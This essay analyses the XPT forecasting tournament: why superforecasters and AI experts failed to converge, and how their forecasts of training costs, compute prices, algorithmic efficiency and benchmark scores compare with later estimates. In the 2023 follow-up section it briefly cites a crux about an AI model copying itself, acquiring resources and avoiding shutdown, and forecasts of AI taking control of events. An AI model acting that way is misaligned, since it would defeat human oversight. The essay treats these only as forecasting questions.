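They also don't measure agreement with the experts. For example, five superforecasters might give dates of 2040, 2050, 2060, 2070 and 2080, then change them to 2050, 2055, 2060, 2065 and 2070 after a discussion. Their spread would halve, but their median would stay at 2060. If the experts' median stayed at 2046, the gap between the groups would still be 14 years.

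Comparing the two groups' medians at each stage would show whether the gap narrowed. Hadshar gives the final medians and the changes in spread but no medians for the earlier stages. Those can be calculated from the Forecasting Research Institute's public *xpt-lib*, which contains the anonymised forecasts, each labelled by stage, and the code behind FRI's analysis. The comparison has to use the same people at every stage, because half the experts dropped out.

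*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" across the tournament as a whole, with the largest disagreement on risks from AI. The 2025 journal article by Karger and colleagues also concludes that neither side materially moved the other. Both findings are mainly about the probability of disaster. Given these findings, the groups probably did not come to agree about when advanced AI would arrive, but neither finding measures this directly.

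### The spending question

Discussion did change people's forecasts of training costs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, participants had to predict how much developers would spend on computation in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that forecasts on this question converged more than on most of the other AI questions. He says the AI experts' figure, apparently for 2030, fell by a factor of about 55, from $10 billion to $180 million. The superforecasters had started much lower and moved up only slightly, so most of the convergence came from the experts.

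Training costs have since passed $180 million. Because the question asks for the largest experiment up to the end of 2030, the answer can only rise, so the experts' revised forecast is sure to be too low. Their initial forecast of $10 billion could still be about right. McCluskey's median for 2030 was $12 billion.

An argument in the teams' summaries might have persuaded them. One team noted that if spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion within a couple of years, more than the largest companies could afford. Growth therefore had to slow before spending reached $200 billion, but that is no reason to expect spending to stop at $180 million, less than a thousandth as much.

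McCluskey counted 33 superforecasters, two AI experts and five other experts on the related question of how much computation the largest experiment would use. If the spending question drew a similar group, one or two people could have caused the whole fall in the AI experts' median by revising their forecasts or leaving. McCluskey thought the fall probably indicated something important, but could not say what.

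In this case, the better-informed group was persuaded to replace a forecast that was at least plausible with one that was wrong. The usual complaint about the tournament is that people failed to persuade one another, but agreement would have been valuable only if discussion tended to favour the better argument.

### Why debate changed so little

Fatigue is the simplest explanation. McCluskey found the first round of discussion moderately useful, but says that discussion became drastically less useful after a couple of weeks, and the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

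Near the end, teams read one another's written summaries, and McCluskey recalls that other teams had rarely thought of anything important that his own had missed. If that was typical, participants had already seen the main arguments without being persuaded, so more effort in the last stage might not have changed much.

Dropout shifted the balance toward superforecasters, because experts left at more than twice the rate superforecasters did. The required question on the probability of extinction from AI had 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts. On optional questions the balance could be much more uneven. McCluskey suspects that this created mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. He also thinks superforecasters were probably more persuasive, since they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

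That fits how the forecasts moved. McCluskey writes that AI experts and superforecasters came somewhat closer on AI risk during the persuasion stages, even though the superforecasters were becoming more sceptical. The experts must therefore have lowered their estimates by more than the superforecasters did, and they also moved toward the superforecasters' view on spending.

Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue about complicated subjects in comment threads, where replies arrived hours or days later, and a few wished they could have arranged calls. McCluskey says that the software often hid people's forecasts from others because they had entered something in the wrong order.

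McCluskey's one clear success came from finding out exactly what a sceptical participant doubted. The participant thought it was a deep mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the participant began to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that the man had similar doubts that he never got round to describing, and a long comment thread is a poor way to uncover them.

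In the discussion published with McCluskey's account, one of the experts remembers persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk, partly by clearing up misunderstandings about what the questions meant, but agrees that the overall change was small. Some of that change probably came from people understanding the questions better rather than changing their views.

The experts may also have offered superforecasters too little new information to justify deferring to them. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met.

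He also blames himself. Many superforecasters believed that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He was unprepared to argue in 2022 that the public was underrating AI, because he had spent so much time among people who took it seriously. ChatGPT would have been useful evidence, but it came out a month too late.

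Team loyalty is another possible explanation. Superforecasters and experts spent the second stage in separate teams before they met, long enough to start thinking of each other as opponents. But FRI sorted the teams by type, so teammates often shared a background and an outlook from the beginning. To separate the effect of loyalty from that of prior beliefs, FRI would have had to put some people in mixed teams from the start and compare them with the rest.

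Some observers think the superforecasters deferred to one another. The falling spread of their forecasts is consistent with this, and so is the payment scheme for long-run questions, which rewarded people for predicting what others would say. McCluskey worried that the scheme encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that was hard to explain or verify, although he thought a sincere wish to be accurate might have outweighed these weak incentives. But forecasters who read the same arguments and weigh them sensibly will also converge. A falling standard deviation is not enough to show which happened, particularly when one outlier could have caused the fall.

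Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They write that their results would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs in line with the evidence according to the rules of probability. The results are less puzzling if participants have limited time and attention and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. People who will soon be scored in public have a reason to resist that habit, but a forecast for 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment.

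Karger and colleagues support this with two findings. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people would be about AI in the long run.

The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence for the theory. A person who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s will give moderate forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100, even without wishful or fearful thinking. Misjudging other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, since participants earned money for predicting them correctly and had months of written discussion to draw on. But that finding covers only one side. The theory should apply equally to superforecasters who had decided that AI was overhyped, and they were the less accurate group on the AI benchmarks.

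The theory also implies that people should argue more productively about questions that resolve soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, participants agreed more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, as the theory predicts. But less can happen in two years than in eighty, so forecasters have less room to disagree about the near term, whatever their motives. The spending question had a 2024 deadline and a financial incentive, and participants' forecasts converged, though they turned out to be wrong. The prospect of feedback may have made participants more willing to change their forecasts.

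### The 2023 follow-up

FRI designed its next project to rule out several of these explanations. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. FRI recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

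At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The concerned group's modest shift was partly a response to outside events, since three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

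The participants had talked in video calls, concentrated on one subject and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. Fatigue and arguing through comment threads are therefore unlikely to be the main reasons the XPT's participants did not converge. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject instead of 50 to 100.

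His conclusion may not apply to the typical XPT participant, because FRI chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement, and people with extreme views may be harder to move. Rosenberg and colleagues tracked changes in forecasts of catastrophe, so the project shows less about whether people would revise their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Both groups therefore typically thought it likely this century. They could still have expected it in different decades, because two people can both give 90% by 2100 while one expects it around 2035 and the other around 2080.

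The two groups disagreed widely about what would follow. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that a machine would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, or that many less common tasks would still need people.

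The 14-year gap in the XPT therefore reflects only part of the disagreement about timing. Even if superforecasters and experts had agreed on the year for the four tests, they could still have been centuries apart on when AI would take control of events. The sceptics still gave a 30% chance, over the next thousand years, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave 40%, with most of that probability falling before 2100.

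Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. Progress in many AI capabilities, which the XPT's benchmark questions measured, was a weak crux. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

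Even a good crux was unlikely to move the sceptics' forecasts much, because they doubted that the finding would occur. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So for a sceptic, 0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*, where *x* is her estimate if the finding never comes. That makes *x* about 0.09%, so she is 99% sure that her estimate in 2030 will be almost the same as it is now.

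Different starting points lay behind this. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people would mainly treat such a change as a sign that new information had emerged, though a wish to fit in could produce the same pattern.

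Later events have moved forecasters in both camps, though slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* tracks a newer panel's forecasts of how important AI will be. Between the first wave and the eighth, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original answer. But the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and that answer replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice among superforecasters.

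## Forecasts of AI compute and spending against what happened

The XPT's questions on the largest training run, its cost, the price of computation and ImageNet training efficiency all had a deadline at the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 38 resolved questions gives no results for these, and its average for AI covers only three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone checking these forecasts has to rely on outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, computation and spending.

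Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' answers to three of the questions. The growth rates are averages that Hadshar inferred from forecasts for two dates.

| Quantity | Superforecasters' median | Their 90% range | Epoch's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 | $10–70 million | $61 million in 2023 |
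| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years | about 9.5 months |
| Operations per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Time for the price to halve | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years | about 3 years |
| Time for ImageNet training to need half the computation | 1.6 years | 1.5–3.4 years | 9 months |

### The largest training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Hadshar's comparison leaves out the question about the size of the largest run, but the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 imply an answer. Spending of $35 million at 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying two medians is crude, so this is only a rough estimate of the run they expected.

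Metaculus asked its own forecasters about the same quantity, measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* resolved at 31,700 for one date and 321,000 for a later one, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The larger figure is close to what the superforecasters' forecasts imply, so they may have misjudged the size of training runs less than the cost.

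*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A year earlier, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave an 81% chance that a US developer would train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027.

The superforecasters' median cost forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ operations at the price their forecasts imply for that year. Epoch AI estimated that chips, power and data would probably allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by then, a thousand times as many. Developers would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale, and the superforecasters' forecasts suggest that they did not expect such investment.

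### What the largest run cost

The median forecast of the cost for the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among all experts. The AI experts' median for 2030 was $180 million, after discussion lowered it from a much higher figure. Only five to seven AI experts answered these questions, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters, so FRI used the 14 to 19 experts from all fields in its comparisons.

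Hadshar's doubling time of 8.4 years implies that the superforecasters expected growth of only about 9% a year (2^(1/8.4) − 1). At that rate, $35 million in 2024 would double about 3.1 times by 2050 (26 ÷ 8.4), growing by a factor of about 8.5 to roughly $300 million.

The superforecasters apparently expected growth to slow after 2030 rather than continue at that steady rate. Their forecasts for spending on the largest run rise by a modest 19% or so a year, from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030. They then rise by less than 6% a year to $300 million in 2050, only slightly faster than a healthy economy grows.

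Actual training costs had probably passed the participants' median forecast for 2024, $35 million, before the tournament closed in October 2022. Cottier, a researcher at Epoch, later estimated that OpenAI spent $43 million on computation to train GPT-4 in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute also cites a figure of $50 million as of August 2022. Participants could not have looked up GPT-4's cost, because it was unclear at the time.

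Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, slightly above the experts' median forecast for 2024. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. These costs are amortised, so they include hardware only for the part of its useful life used by the training run.

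At that rate, $61 million would grow to about $146 million in 2024. Epoch's earlier, slower range of 34% to 91% a year gives $82 million to $117 million. Even the lowest of these figures is above $70 million, the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. Extending the same calculations to 2026 gives $147 million to about $840 million, and all but the lowest result exceed the AI experts' forecast of $180 million for 2030. These projections all start from one uncertain figure, so they show only the likely scale of the forecasters' error.

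The superforecasters' high-end forecasts were low too. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was $70 million, and Hadshar's doubling time for forecasts at that level is 6.7 years, which implies about $1 billion in 2050. The typical superforecaster therefore saw a 5% chance that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2050. If the trend in *The rising costs* continues, the largest run will cost more than that by 2027.

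Fortune (2024) published a projection from Epoch that the hardware for the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030, which is 1,400 times the superforecasters' median for that year. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla described the figure as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Epoch's figure is higher partly because it covers buying the hardware rather than using it for one run, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

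### Why the teams expected low costs

Spending forecasts depended almost entirely on the forecaster's starting point. One team explained that its lower forecasts, including its median, multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Its higher forecasts followed Ajeya Cotra in starting from how much companies could afford and assuming that spending would climb quickly towards that limit.

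Forecasters who started from current training costs thought those costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, and noted that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and Google's 2022 language model PaLM had cost about the same. Another team pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although the trend the team was using implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

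The forecasters compared costs with a trend that was probably too steep. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data suggested about six months. Costs looked flat compared with the older trend, even though they were growing quickly. Multiplying the $4.6 million that the team quoted for GPT-3 in 2020 by 2.4 each year gives about $150 million in 2024. The forecasters did not have the 2.4 figure, but they could have considered a growth rate between the 2018 trend and zero.

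The team that argued growth could not last extrapolated the same steep trend to conclude that it would soon reach $200 billion. But growth can slow greatly and still exceed a forecast of 9% a year.

Some teams also treated budgets as more or less fixed. "The days of 'easy money' may be over," one team wrote, citing cuts at Meta and Google. This was a common view in 2022, and Cotra herself had become less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen. Budgets have instead grown. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate, the $300 million that superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost in 2050 would cover less than three days of spending, though most of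 such a budget goes on things other than a single training run, including experiments and serving customers.

A few participants suspected that researchers had been spending to show off and would soon stop. Others argued that companies would spend more as AI became more valuable and well-funded rivals competed. The second group has been right so far. Epoch AI attributes the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to their rapidly rising revenue and funding, and reports that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion.

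Limits could still slow growth, though. According to the same analysis, the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. After that, they could expand only as fast as total supply, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Even at that rate, growth would be far above the superforecasters' forecast.

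Teams also thought that a shortage of text would keep models small. DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model had suggested that developers lacked the data to efficiently train models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't check this directly, but its estimated cost was well above $10 million despite the concern about data.

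Sceptics also argued that total spending could rise faster than the size of a single training run, and this has held up better, although nobody in the tournament described exactly what happened. One team suggested that developers might move towards modular systems, keeping each experiment small while total spending rose. Others expected better algorithms to offset the demand for larger runs. Anthropic's total annual spending on computing has grown roughly ninetyfold since 2023, yet most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning for expanding what its models can do.

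### Settling a question when the figures are private

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, and the XPT question covers both released and unreleased models. If there is no authoritative source, a panel of experts must decide. The panel would have to estimate the amount of computation from what is known about a model's size, data, hardware and training time, then multiply it by a unit price that depends on private contracts.

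Even Epoch's $61 million estimate for 2023 starts from what FRI's account calls a "tentative guess" at GPT-4's cost. Estimates can also cover different expenses. *The rising costs* covers staff as well as chips, energy and networking, and finds that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4. The XPT question covers only computation, so if a panel used a figure that included salaries, the forecasts would look worse than they were.

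In Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure, Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. According to a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the company's figure includes the training that follows the initial phase of learning to predict text. If outsiders overestimated the computation for Claude, they may have done the same for other companies' models, since they use much the same methods for all of them.

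The $50 million estimate for GPT-4 would have to be 43% too high for the true cost to equal the superforecasters' median of $35 million. That is possible, but the question ran until the end of 2024, so every other developer's runs during the following two years would also have to have cost no more than $35 million. The experts' forecast of $60 million is easier to defend, because the true answer could be close to it if the estimates for later runs are moderately too high.

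Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that it covers "most" of the year's models, so the most powerful ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. And it covers only Anthropic, whereas the XPT question is about the largest run by anyone.

A run at the disclosed limit of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $26 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2025 and about $143 million at the superforecasters' price for 2024. Its cost could therefore have been less than the superforecasters' spending forecast for 2024, or four times that forecast.

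Some expensive training runs may also be unpublished. Cotra expected the most expensive run at any time to be for an unreleased or proprietary model, and guessed in 2020 that such runs were already two to eight times larger than the largest published one. XPT teams hardly discussed this, and Hadshar could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misread the question. Multiplying the XPT forecast of $35 million by eight gives $280 million, close to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025, so leaving out unpublished runs could account for much of the difference between the forecasts.

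### The price of computation

FRI asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a gigaFLOPS (a billion operations a second) on a widely used processor. Hadshar converted the answers into operations per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷. Epoch estimated that 4.2 × 10¹⁸ was available in 2023, which is six times that median and nearly three times the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. Epoch found that the best chips improved by about 26% a year. Extending that trend gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar at the end of 2024 and more than 8 × 10¹⁸ in 2026.

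The forecasts imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, so that a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2030 and 6 × 10¹⁹ in 2050. At that pace, the price would not fall to the one Epoch gives for 2023 until about 2035.

Much of this happened because many forecasters relied on an out-of-date Wikipedia article, linked in the question, that left out Nvidia's newer data-centre chips. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that most people were predicting prices worse than those "already achieved". Despite the team's note, the group's median still reflected the error. The correct answer was available at the time, which makes this a worse failure than misjudging a trend.

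Cotra's estimate was much closer after she corrected it in 2022. Her 2020 model assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, fewer than the superforecasters forecast for 2024. Her update raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 chip provided two to three times as much computing power per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. Together, these changes multiply the estimate by 6 to 13.5, and she settled on about 9.5.

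Some of the difference between Cotra's figure and the XPT's arises because the question required forecasters to use a chip's retail price at release, without the discounts that large buyers get. Hadshar says two- to threefold discounts would explain most of the gap. With those discounts, Cotra's figure would still be 1.8 to 2.7 times the superforecasters'.

Epoch's price probably also understates what developers pay for compute in real training runs, because idle chips, older hardware and rental margins all add to the cost. At Epoch's 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, $100 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times the highest result Metaculus has recorded. So the superforecasters' number, though a poor answer to the question about chips, may have been a more reasonable guide to the cost of training.

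For later decades, teams relied mostly on general arguments. Some expected optical or quantum computing to cut prices abruptly, or a return to the faster improvement of earlier decades. Others cited physical limits, scarce materials, weaker demand for efficiency and a possible war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Cotra considers her forecast of compute prices the least robust part of her work and trusts it only until about 2040. Events up to 2026 cannot settle the disagreement about later decades.

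### Training efficiency on ImageNet

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. FRI asked forecasters how many times less computation researchers would need by 2024 and 2030 to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network whose success at classifying ImageNet photographs in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom.

OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown had already measured the first seven years. They retrained leading classifiers until each was as accurate as AlexNet and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet, the best network of 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

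One XPT team extrapolated from that record. A 44-fold gain over seven years means a factor of about 1.72 a year. The team treated 44 as the value for 2020 and multiplied it by 8.7, for four years of growth, to get 382 for 2024. Ten years of growth from 2020 gave 9,768 for 2030. But the measurement dates from May 2019, and the same rate from that date gives about 900 for the end of 2024.

People who extrapolated in this way gave forecasts above the median. Others expected improvement to slow because they thought researchers were more interested in enormous models than efficient ones, or that image classifiers would soon be good enough. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that the requirement halves every 1.6 years, a gain of about 13-fold between 2024 and 2030. The team's extrapolation gives a gain of almost 26-fold over the same period.

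Later research suggests that even the forecasters who extrapolated past trends were too cautious. In December 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computer vision algorithms had been improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which halved the computation needed about every nine months. The superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23.

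Whether the 2024 forecasts were right may depend on which source the judges use. The question relied on a table that OpenAI had last updated in May 2019, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted a new entry. Taken literally, that table gives 44, while the older trend gives about 900 and halving every nine months gives about 8,000. A forecaster who expected no further progress could be judged right even if progress had continued, because researchers had stopped reporting results to OpenAI.

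### What the forecasts imply in the biological anchors model

Cotra's biological anchors model, from 2020, uses forecasts like these to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra bases her guesses on the computing power of the human brain, the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, and the information in the genome. They differ enormously, so she spreads her probability over many orders of magnitude.
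2. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. For each year, multiply the money that developers would put into their largest run by the number of operations a dollar buys.
4. Add up the probability of all the requirements that this amount of computation would meet.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 10²⁶, 10²⁸, 10³⁰, 10³² or 10³⁴ operations. A developer who can afford 10³⁰ has enough in three of the five cases, a 60% chance. If the budget buys 100 times less, the chance falls only to 40%. Because the requirement is so uncertain, even large changes in spending change the probability only moderately.

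Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of how much computation is required and replaced her inputs for price, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters'. Cotra had assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters expected halving to take 4.1 years. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025 and spending that doubled every 2.5 years from then, while they expected a $35 million run and a doubling every 8.4 years.

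She started from the largest technology companies, which each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value for a sufficiently promising project. From this she inferred that a developer might spend about $100 billion on computation for a single run by 2040. She capped long-term spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

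At the superforecasters' growth rate, the largest training run in 2040 would cost about $131 million, some 760 times less than in Cotra's 2020 model. Because they also expected prices to fall more slowly, their forecasts imply nearly 2,000 times less computation than hers. They expected faster algorithmic progress, with the required computation halving every 1.6 years rather than Cotra's two to 3.5, which narrows the gap by a factor of between 4 and 34 by 2040. Developers would still have the equivalent of between 50 and 500 times less computation than in Cotra's model.

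Here is what the model produces:

| Inputs | Enough computation affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median date for transformative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive inputs | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative inputs | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

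In another post, Hadshar gives about 2080 for the superforecasters' medians. The later date fits the model better, since the model puts the probability at about 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% around 2088.

Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative rows as a 90% range, but each row uses an extreme value for every input. If errors on price, spending and algorithms were unrelated, all three would rarely be extreme in the same direction, and the true 90% range would be narrower. The rows make more sense as outer limits on what the superforecasters' answers can support. Even the aggressive inputs give a lower probability than Cotra's for every date.

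The experts' inputs were often closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by about a factor of ten, but they produced similar results in the model. The exception was the experts' most aggressive set of inputs, which gives a 51% chance by 2050, higher than Cotra's 46%.

Spending growth causes more of the difference than any other input, followed by the rate at which prices fall. The algorithm forecasts rely on ImageNet, which represents AI in general poorly, but this affects the results less than one might expect. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than they had in the past, because researchers can target a narrow test more easily than a vague goal. When Hadshar made a similar adjustment, lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, the results barely changed.

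### The same forecasts in Epoch's model

Epoch released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It resembles Cotra's, but it estimates the computation required by extrapolating scaling laws instead of using biology. FRI again replaced the inputs on spending and algorithms, and Hadshar reports these results:

| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
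| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Annual growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The model uses random sampling, so its results vary slightly between runs, and these figures are averages of five runs. The contrast in spending growth is more striking because the XPT's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's are 80% intervals. Even at 90%, the superforecasters' interval ends at 11%, far below the 34% where Epoch's begins. On algorithms, the experts' range slightly overlaps the one shown for Epoch but is entirely below the 0.35 to 0.75 that Erdil and Besiroglu found for computer vision.

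The starting cost has very little effect on the dates. If superforecasters had put the cost of the largest run in 2024 at $100 million and kept the same growth rate, the model's date would still have been decades after Epoch's. Their error about GPT-4 matters mainly because it suggests they had misjudged how fast spending was growing.

Epoch extrapolated its inputs from past trends, and its researchers do not present the result as their considered view. They also had information that the XPT's participants lacked, because the analyses of spending and algorithmic progress they used, and the estimate of GPT-4's cost, came out after forecasting had closed.

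### Why these dates are not the forecasters' own

When FRI asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With superforecasters' inputs, the biological anchors model gives about 35% by that year, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Experts' direct answer was 16%, while the Direct Approach gives 65% with their inputs. Rounding or a few unusual respondents can't explain gaps this large.

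The forecasters never estimated how much computation transformative AI would require, and their discussions suggest that most would have rejected the models' assumptions. Cotra's results are very sensitive to the estimated requirement. Hadshar points out that even the superforecasters' small budgets are compatible with very short timelines if the requirement is low enough. A much higher requirement would exceed any plausible budget this century.

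Being able to afford the computation is also different from having the system. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when developers might still lack suitable data or have testing to finish. She expected it to understate the chance in the distant future, because researchers might have found another route by then. FRI's survey also required growth above 15% in a year, which Cotra's definition does not. A superforecaster could consistently accept a 35% chance that the computation becomes affordable by 2070 and give only about a one in nine chance that such growth would follow by then.

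Cotra's $100 billion figure is for a company that has already spent $1 billion on a training run and has good reason to think that a larger one could produce a transformative model. The XPT question did not include these conditions. Superforecasters who thought transformative AI unlikely this century had little reason to predict enormous spending on it, so their low spending forecasts partly reflect their scepticism about AI. Putting those forecasts into the models treats a result of that scepticism as an independent reason to expect transformative AI to arrive late.

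## Forecasts of benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad against what happened

The questions about AI's abilities have clearer answers than the ones about compute and spending. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the forecasts for three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and for the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On all four, AI did better than either group expected. These are the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

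| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts (AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. But when FRI also counted questions on other subjects, the two groups were equally accurate.

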